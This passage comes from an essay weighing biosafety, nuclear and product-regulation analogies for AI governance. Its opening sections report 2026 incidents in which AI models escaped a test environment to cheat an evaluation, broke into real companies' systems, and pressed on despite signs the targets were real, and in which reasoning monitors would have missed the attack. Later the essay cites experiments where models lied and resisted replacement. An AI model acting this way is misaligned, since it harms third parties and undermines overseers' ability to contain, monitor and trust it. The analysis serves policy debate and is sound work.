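On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI. Days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported that two models had escaped a controlled environment to cheat on an evaluation, using a software flaw that nobody had known about.

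Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and published its findings on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each of the three incidents, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

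In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another firm's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

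On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It also withdrew part of its earlier explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It now judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

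The phrase "laboratory leak" fits these incidents in several ways. Companies were testing something because it might be dangerous, and they relied on a barrier that failed. Anthropic and its testing partner believed the environment was sealed, much as the American health officials believed their samples were dead. Detection was also slow. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, and the January incident came to light only in August. Like accidental infections in laboratories, such events may be more common than the reports suggest.

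The phrase misleads in other ways. A virus that escapes can multiply beyond anyone's control, whereas the Claude models stayed on the company's computers and only their actions reached the outside, so ending the test ended the attack. A virus also doesn't look for a way out, as OpenAI's models did when they exploited the flaw. Better containment would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but it would not have corrected the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, but this was not a leak, because British government testers had deliberately given it internet access.

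The Mythos 5 incident also shows how safeguards can fail together. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed this attack because they also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Other safeguards, including the filters on a model already on sale, would have blocked the attack.

### Manheim's objection

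David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* challenges the comparison most directly. Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences, while AI could also attack computers, infrastructure, markets and political systems, few of which were built to resist it. Societies already have vaccines, disease surveillance and a treaty against biological weapons, but nothing as developed for AI. Laboratory workers also have a personal incentive to follow safety rules, since they would be the first to fall ill. Manheim saw no such incentive for AI researchers, many of whom opposed safeguards.

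Manheim's statement that there were no standards for developing risky new AI systems has dated, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Readers objected that pathogens can attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists wouldn't call their field well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have reliable ways to test an answer, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

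A reader named Steve made the more basic objection that a difference matters only if it undermines the point a particular comparison is meant to make. This agrees with Bartha's test. Manheim answered that people do make sweeping comparisons, such as that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens, and that these mislead them. He accepted narrower comparisons, such as that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, without appreciating the danger if it escapes control.

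Steve is right about the logic, and Manheim accurately describes how people often argue. The differences Manheim lists also do not all support the same conclusion. If AI can do harm in more ways than pathogens can, and the defences against it are weaker, the case for caution is stronger for AI. These differences do undermine the hope that copying biosafety institutions would be enough.

### What containment leaves out

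The comparison is useful for thinking about accidents, because ordinary human error has caused barriers to fail in both fields. It is also useful for thinking about publication. Nobody could take back the list of mutations after the ferret papers appeared, and a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it for anyone to download. But the comparison understates the problem with releasing a model. A reader of the papers would still need a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus, while a downloaded model is ready to run on suitable computers, and whoever downloads it can remove the safeguards.

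Containment is a poor guide to what happens after a model is developed, because companies build AI to release it. Fouchier could learn what he wanted from a virus that never left its cabinet, but customers cannot use a model that never leaves the laboratory. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was already on the market, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Once a model is released, customers can misuse it and do harm without any leak. An AI system might also pursue aims its makers did not want, which a virus cannot do. The Claude incidents are only a partial example, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, but the system did choose harmful means that its makers had not foreseen.

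The benefits also differ. Gain-of-function research offers knowledge about a few diseases, while AI already helps people with many kinds of work, so a risk that is too high for a flu experiment might be acceptable for AI. But one test from the flu debate still applies. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) draw on the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics, to argue that a dangerous experiment is justified only if its benefits outweigh its risks and could not be achieved by a safer method. Someone who defends building superintelligence for the sake of medical cures would have to show that narrower AI systems, built only for medical research, could not deliver most of those cures.

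## Checking the nuclear weapons comparison

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons worry more about which governments will get it, and what those governments will risk to be first, than about something dangerous escaping, which is the main fear of people who compare AI to pathogens. Many look to nuclear history for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so.

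### What 43 works took from nuclear history

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists for more. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case, but left out those that mentioned the analogy without examining any nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing treaties cover AI weapons.

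Some of the works examine how scientists and governments handled the bomb in its first years, and others borrow ideas from Cold War strategy. Many look for models for treaties and international bodies, especially in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. The rest draw on domestic safety rules, including those for reactors.

The papers that compare AI with nuclear weapons broadly agree on the similarities. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. The papers also agree on the main differences. AI is software, it advances faster, private companies lead its development, inspectors would find it harder to monitor, and governments do not agree on the danger.

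Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. It gives people a vocabulary for strategy and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it widens the range of policies they are willing to consider. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. But Hatz selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and their authors presumably thought that history was worth studying. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the comparison than of how well it works.

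AI need not closely resemble nuclear weapons for the comparison to widen the range of policies considered. In 1946 American officials seriously proposed handing their atomic weapons to an international authority, so such offers are at least politically possible.

The proposal for "mutual assured AI malfunction" adapts mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. In the AI version, a country that tried to dominate others through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. The nuclear threat deterred countries from using a weapon they already had, whereas this one would deter them from building something, so the name may wrongly suggest a stable stand-off. The closer precedent is the American debate over attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. *International Control of Powerful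 Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that several generals favoured force, and that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. The government held back partly because a strike would probably have started a general war.

Using the comparison as a warning requires more similarity between nuclear weapons and AI than any other use of it, because the failure of a nuclear policy is evidence about AI only if the cause of that failure is also present in AI development.

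### The Manhattan Project as a race

In 2024 a US government commission called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The implied argument is that a country racing for a decisive technology should put its money and best scientists into winning.

The race to build the first atomic bomb was partly imaginary. Britain and the United States started their programmes largely because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build one. According to Ord, the British and Americans seem to have done very little spying on the German programme until after D-Day in June 1944. The Americans carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and tested their bomb two months later. Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a reason to race should first show that the rival is racing too. The fact that Chinese companies build advanced models does not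 show that China's government has committed itself to reaching superintelligence first.

The Soviet Union, a wartime ally of the United States, gained the most from the American work. Its spies collected about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate. A summary of a British report reached Moscow in September 1941, two months after the report was finished. News that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb took longer. It arrived in March 1943, about two years after American chemists had first isolated the element.

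Ord infers that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. A developer therefore could not build powerful AI first and then use its lead to make the system safe, so safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of development. The same problem applies to Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause.

The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity. By common estimates, spying saved it one or two years, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors. The Americans therefore kept a much longer lead than Ord's figures suggest, even though their ideas had leaked.

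A thief could copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. That would be like stealing a finished bomb instead of the instructions, except that the owner would still have the original. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that AI projects fall far short of the security needed to stop a determined state. This risk of theft makes Ord's conclusion about safety research stronger for AI than the nuclear history alone would.

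AI companies also show their rivals what is achievable whenever they announce a new ability. Ord considers the equivalent knowledge about nuclear weapons, that a bomb could be built, one of the most important atomic secrets. Governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme once Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

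On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Baruch had adapted an earlier plan, by a group that included Oppenheimer, under which a UN authority would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Baruch gave private industry a larger role and added swift punishments that no country could veto. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a later stage. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with all atomic weapons destroyed within three months. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

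Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to attack. Stalin wanted his own bomb in any case, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the UN veto over punishing violators. Critics considered the veto irrelevant because other countries could go to war with a violator whatever the UN's rules said.

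People now cite this history in arguments about AI. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, such as the IAEA later provided. One failure, under Stalin and at the start of the Cold War, is weak evidence for a general rule, though the rule may be right. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, whereas both the United States and China now have advanced AI.

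A better-supported lesson, from a RAND study that Hatz reviews, is that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. This applies equally to AI, because if China accepted a worldwide freeze that American companies proposed while they were ahead, it would be agreeing to stay second. Inspection would also be a problem for AI, as it was for nuclear weapons, because an inspector who could tell what a data centre was training might also learn secrets its owner wanted to protect.

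### Chips as uranium

Governments could avoid some of that intrusion by tracking chips instead of examining models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are physical goods that few can make, and the quantity of each matters. More fissile material allows a bigger explosion, and the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

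Sastry, Heim and colleagues make a similar comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) but call it inexact. Chips process data during training, which makes them more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. The difference matters because chips, unlike the uranium in a bomb, can be reused to train another model, and taking them away after training does not remove the model they trained.

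Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material, because they give off no radiation. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China. Large training sites are easier to find than chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shows a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus beside a nuclear power station and points out that outsiders can detect and monitor both.

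Controls on chips weaken over time as well. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb of a given design, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI ability. If that requirement falls by two-thirds each year, and export controls hold a rival to a tenth of the computing power a dangerous model now needs, the rival can build that model in about two years without obtaining another chip.

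Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI has no input that governments can restrict as they restrict uranium. But uranium controls did not work especially well at first. By the end of the war Britain and the United States held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets could not quickly use lower-grade ore. The Soviets seized German uranium, which brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, and they had a bomb by 1949. The early controls at most delayed the Soviet bomb, and chip controls can be expected to achieve no more than a delay.

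The more serious difference is that nothing in nuclear history resembles the public release of model weights. Someone with moderate expertise can download them and skip the expensive training. Even a government with perfect control over chips will fail to contain a dangerous model if its developers publish its weights.

### Amodei and Huang on selling chips

Shortly before the Davos meeting in January 2026, President Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its powerful H200 chip to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Dario Amodei said at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). The longer quotation in eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) includes a boast that Boeing made the casings. Amodei was mocking the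 idea that America benefits when its rivals' AI runs on American hardware.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the nuclear weapons comparison "lunacy" in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel suggested enriched uranium instead, which has good and bad uses, Huang called that a "lousy analogy" because China can make chips itself. Later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he told Stanford students that a billion people have Nvidia graphics chips. He said he recommends the chips to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

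The Stanford answer rebuts what Amodei literally said, since a chip is not a weapon and most of its uses are harmless. But it does not settle whether to sell H200s in bulk, just as the safe use of a speck of radioactive americium in many home smoke detectors does not show that governments should sell plutonium.

Huang's point about substitutes is much better. If China can make enough of its own chips, refusing to sell costs Nvidia a market and protects nobody. Patel replied that Huawei's chip has only a half to a third of the H200's performance. Huang said that Chinese firms simply use more of them and have plenty of energy to run them. If Chinese factories can supply the extra chips, Huang is right that exports change little. If they can't, each H200 sold does the work of two or three Huawei chips that China couldn't otherwise get. Patel cited Chinese AI developers who say that a lack of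 computing power holds them back, and Huang accepted that Nvidia's chips are better, so exports probably do help them, though neither man established by how much.

Patel also made Amodei's argument without comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He said Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws in software, and because Anthropic developed this ability first, it could give American companies a month to repair their software before the general release. More chips would let a rival reach that ability sooner and run a million AI hackers instead of a thousand. Huang objected that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. Patel answered that the United States already restricts the technology for making the most advanced memory. This version of the argument supports delaying rivals by months or a few years, which is a far more modest aim than keeping nuclear weapons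 from North Korea and is easier to defend.

Both executives have something to gain. Huang wants to sell chips, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them, although Nvidia had also agreed to invest in Anthropic. In July Huang went further, calling the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). That does not follow from anything he said about chips, because a chip can be quite unlike a bomb even if superintelligence would be dangerous.

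### A general-purpose technology without a Hiroshima

Critics of the nuclear comparison also have objections beyond the treatment of chips. Horowitz and Kahn stress that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They add that even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly weaker AI model is only slightly less useful. They acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting advantage.

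Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, emphasise that companies build far more notable machine learning models than governments do. In 2023 companies produced 51 and governments produced two. Treaties between governments therefore reach AI developers only indirectly. They would rather limit what countries do with AI than try to stop its spread. For example, they suggest that governments notify each other of dangerous incidents and large training runs, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres.

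They also observe that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Hiroshima put atomic energy on the agenda, but the Baruch Plan failed 16 months later. The IAEA was not founded until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. The RAND study attributes the treaty to the superpowers' realization that each could destroy the other and that both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. On this account, a disaster is neither sufficient nor necessary for an agreement. For an agreement on AI, China and the United States would have to conclude that restraint serves them both.

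The other objections apply more to some kinds of AI than to others. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) considers nuclear-style governance suitable for AI that could do serious harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model currently fits that description fairly well, but a dangerous model that anyone can download does not. For such systems, Vermeer draws on the governance of genetic engineering instead.

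### What a bomb cannot do

Apart from the early worry about igniting the atmosphere, people feared the atomic bomb mainly because of what governments might do with it. The comparison is therefore useful for thinking about misuse, the spread of dangerous technology and the pressure to race. It is a poor guide to accidents in which the technology itself acts, because a bomb, like a virus, has no aims of its own. Zaidi and Dafoe note that bombs and power plants are not intelligent, adaptive systems, so their accidents are probably easier to manage than AI accidents.

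Amodei's remark about North Korea treats the danger of AI chips as depending on who buys them, but models from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into outside systems in 2026. In a nuclear arms race, the main fear is coming second. But if the first developer of superintelligence has a 20% chance of losing control of it, coming first does not reduce that risk, and hurrying may increase it.

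The comparison also understates what countries would give up by forgoing AI. A country that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons gave up nothing its citizens used every day, and it could still run reactors, because making bomb-grade material is a separate step. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Governments could limit only the largest training runs and leave existing models in use, which would sacrifice far less than banning AI. But this would still delay whatever medicines and other benefits stronger models might bring, and the NPT's success is not evidence that countries would accept that delay.

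## Checking the regulation comparison: aircraft, medicines and food

Governments control most dangerous products through their own inspectors and licensing offices, without any treaty. Advocates of AI regulation often ask why food gets stricter checks than frontier models. Stuart Russell told a London audience in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems", according to *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023). Yoshua Bengio made the same comparison in his April 2025 TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence*, a June 2025 commentary in the Times Union, noted that a New York food vendor needs a licence, a food safety course and a health inspection. By October 2026 Microsoft, which sells AI, was making the argument too. Its president, Brad Smith, said that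 milk and washing machines face more safety rules than AI does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026).

Max Tegmark illustrated the claim with a hypothetical story in a July 2026 interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. In the story, he opens a sandwich shop in New York, and an inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell anything. Tegmark says he will instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots he cannot control. The inspector replies that all of this is legal.

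Existing law already covers some of this. New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal intent since November 2025, and anyone who knowingly helps terrorists make a biological weapon commits a federal crime, whether or not they use software. But Tegmark is right that no inspector has to visit an AI company before it releases a model.

### The rules in force in December 2026

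The European Union has the most demanding law on frontier models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to document them. For the most powerful models, companies must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this group. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for hiring software.

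California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

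The United States still had no federal equivalent of the AI Act in late October, according to Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026), though general laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection apply to AI. Amodei's ideas for a federal law were still proposals in early December. Parekh notes that they will go to a Congress that Democrats control from January.

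The breakout of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was an early test of these rules. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported it to the European regulator, and that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Under California's definition of an incident, for example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report this only if somebody dies or is injured, so a model could break into several companies without the developer having to report it.

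AI is therefore now subject to some regulation, but a company in Europe or the United States can still release a frontier model without official approval. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only with the companies' agreement. China requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release, but the assessment is largely about content.

The penalties are also light. Russell proposed in 2023 that governments should immediately withdraw any AI system that copies itself or hacks into other computers, and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would be fined $1 billion under his proposal, compared with a maximum of $300 million under the European rules and $1 million per violation under the Californian ones.

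People who repeat the sandwich claim usually want more regulation, but the claim could also help companies that want less. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are using warnings of catastrophe to ask for a regulator of their own, immunity from laws against collusion, and an end to state rules. Anyone who believes that no law applies to AI may agree to this without noticing that it gives up laws that already apply.

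### Inspecting the kitchen or approving the product

A shop can sell a new sandwich without getting it approved, but a health inspector checks the kitchen, the refrigerator and the staff's habits. In Europe, the maker of a washing machine normally tests its own product and declares that it meets the standards. These comparisons support inspections, record-keeping and recalls. Most of Smith's proposals are of this kind. He wants companies to write incident reports and to tell victims when a rogue AI agent breaches their systems, and he wants an "emergency brake". A government could require all of this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

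Russell also asked his London audience whether they would board an untested plane. That comparison supports a much stronger demand, that developers prove a model safe before anyone uses it. Rao's *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (2026) reports that in October 2026 one of the researchers often called the godfathers of AI said society should approach AI as it does medicine or aviation. Bengio has called for an American agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with formal review before deployment, according to DigiconAsia's *Canadian AI pioneer's 2023 warning on AI regulation brought to bear* (2026).

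### What regulators ask for before use

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests, and needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to people. It then usually runs three phases of trials, the first with a few dozen volunteers, the second with up to several hundred patients, and the third often with 300 to 3,000. The FDA weighs the drug's harms against its benefits for patients with the disease, and sets no general limit on the risk. The trials can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients dies from the drug, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of death is still about one in 1,000.

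Aircraft regulators do set a number. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. They reached this figure by working backwards:

1. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours.
3. An airliner might have about 100 possible failures of this kind, so each could have a hundredth of that allowance, which is one in a billion.

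No manufacturer can test this directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If three hydraulic systems fail independently, each once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

American regulators' benchmark for nuclear reactors is one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation, and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five large ones have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the benchmark rate. Many of those years were in countries with other rules, but the record still shows that setting a target doesn't guarantee that reactors will meet it.

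Airlines have done better. In 2024 they had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or about one in 5.8 million. If each flight carried a 1% risk, there would be about 1,100 fatal crashes a day. Critics of the AI companies point to this gap, as in the story of the aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. But a risk per flight is hard to compare with a risk from the whole of AI development. Reactors make a fairer comparison, because a risk spread over ten years can be turned into a yearly one:

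| Event | Risk |
|---|---|
| Fatal accident on an airline flight, 2024 | 1 in 5.8 million flights |
| One type of catastrophic aircraft failure, design limit | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| Reactor core damage, US benchmark | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Large early release from a reactor, US benchmark | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| AI catastrophe, if the risk is 1% over ten years | About 1 in 1,000 a year |
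| AI catastrophe, if the risk is 10% over ten years | About 1 in 95 a year |

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, or 100 times the yearly benchmark for core damage. Evan Hubinger says the risk from AI is higher than that. He was also talking about the death of all humans, whereas core damage can happen without killing anyone, as it did at Three Mile Island. If the worried researchers are right, the table shows how far AI developers would have to go to meet an ordinary standard, but it isn't evidence for the researchers' estimates.

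### Affirmative safety

Companies can sell many products until somebody shows they are harmful. Under affirmative safety, an approach some researchers recommend for advanced AI, the developer must first show that the risk is below a threshold. A regulator would define the harm and set the threshold, the developer would submit its evidence, and independent experts would check it for mistakes. If the evidence fell short, the developer could not go ahead, even if nobody had shown the model was dangerous.

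Bengio supports this division of labour in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), where he says that the developer needs to show that a system is trustworthy, and that nobody should believe a company merely because it promises that everything will be fine. The company is also best placed to produce the evidence, since it has the model and its training records.

Producing enough evidence would be difficult. To show by testing alone that a model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 situations, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Those tests would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way outside the tests. Developers also can't easily copy the engineers' method of combining failure rates, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates.

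Even engineers can misjudge how likely a failure is. The designers of the DC-10 airliner considered losing all three hydraulic systems so unlikely that they provided no procedure for it. In 1989 an engine broke apart on a DC-10 over Iowa, the debris disabled all three systems, and 112 people died. The regulator must also be able to check the developer's work. American officials had left much of the assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

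### Thalidomide and rules written after disasters

Aviation and drug rules followed many accidents, and nobody has a comparable record of failures for superintelligence. Aircraft certification rules are based partly on what investigators learned from wrecks. In the United States, the law requiring drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug dates from 1938, a year after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

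Tegmark cites thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as an example of a problem that regulation fixed. The full history supports his case more strongly. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with these defects, but only 17 recorded cases were in the United States, where companies already had to submit safety evidence. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the drug, did not know that it harmed unborn children, but she kept sending the application back because the company's evidence was inadequate. The drug was still unapproved when news of the birth defects arrived in late 1961.

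Kelsey's refusal shows that a burden of proof can protect people from a danger nobody has identified. A regulator doesn't need to know every way a product can fail if the product stays off the market by default. But Kelsey at least knew what good evidence about a sedative would look like.

### The drug lag

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Critics have claimed ever since that stricter reviews create a "drug lag" that deprives patients of useful treatments. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) mentions this dispute. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the law changed. Patients who die because a drug is late are hard to identify, so officials have more to fear from approving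 a bad drug than from delaying a good one.

Defenders of the law answer that the fall began before 1962 and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Practolol, a drug that slows the heart, is evidence for both sides. It was on sale in Britain in the early 1970s but not in the United States, and critics of the FDA argued that it could save thousands of heart patients a year. It then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Part of the delay was avoidable. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and review times roughly halved by the end of the decade.

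A slow AI regulator could likewise cause deaths by holding up models that discover medicines. But if waiting a year cuts the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, it saves 800,000 lives on average, so waiting would be a mistake only if the delayed models would have saved more than that in the year. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, as Bostrom hopes, waiting would have to reduce the risk by far more to be worthwhile.

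### The analogy trap

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object to fitting AI into older legal categories, which they call the "analogy trap". In their view, lawmakers treat AI as a product, as infrastructure and as an online platform, sometimes in the same law, and end up with rules that conflict or leave gaps. They compare this to the treatment of Bitcoin, which American authorities class as property for tax and as a commodity for trading. They consider certification like that used for aviation, drugs or nuclear plants useful for some risks. But it depends on being able to specify and contain the risks in advance, and AI systems adapt, interact with one another and produce things nobody planned.

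Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would rather treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and limit their power through checks and balances. Their proposal is also an analogy, since it compares an AI system to a government or a company. It doesn't settle which systems qualify or who pays for the damage they do.

Their objection is a good reason not to copy the aviation rulebook, but a weaker reason not to make developers prove safety, because a regulator could demand proof for an actor as well as for a product. The law also already deals with things that behave unpredictably. Solove (2026), in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, compares AI to tigers, which he says are far more regulated. Under a long-standing common-law rule, someone who keeps a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful they were, and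 a court can apply that rule without predicting what the animal will do.

But liability works only if the keeper can pay. Solove quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing for its public offering that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so governments need rules that apply before the worst outcomes happen.

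### When nobody can measure the risk

The remaining objection is that nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, which critics also said about the survey figures. Taylor reported a further objection from David van Weel, a NATO official who spoke at the same London festival as Russell, that rules based on the AI of the day would be obsolete within two years. Bengio agrees that the science of AI safety cannot yet provide strong assurances. In *Why and how to regulate Frontier AI?*, he concludes that the law should give companies a reason to invest in better tests rather than prescribe particular ones.

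In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that the precautionary principle applies precisely when a harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. The principle is that people should hold off on an action that might be disastrous until they understand it better. He compared AI to geoengineering, which he said people avoid because climate models are not good enough to show that it would do more good than harm. A year later he said that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him, as quoted by 80000_Hours (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*.

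Stated that broadly, the principle would forbid too much, because someone can imagine a disaster from almost any new technology. The particle colliders would have failed a test that required certainty. Bengio needs evidence that the danger is more than imaginary. He offers some, including experiments in which models lied about their actions and tried to avoid replacement, and the breakouts of summer 2026 add to it. This evidence shows that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes. It doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, but it is enough to justify asking developers to explain why their next model will be safe.

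People who call for an FDA for AI should acknowledge that it would currently be much stricter than the FDA is with drugs. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, but companies know how to win approval and regularly do. If no developer can show that the risk from superintelligence is below one in 10,000 a year, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application for such a system until the science improved. That would be a moratorium, which may be the right policy, but the comparison with medicines makes it sound like a routine approval process. The regulator could still license weaker models, for which the evidence is better.

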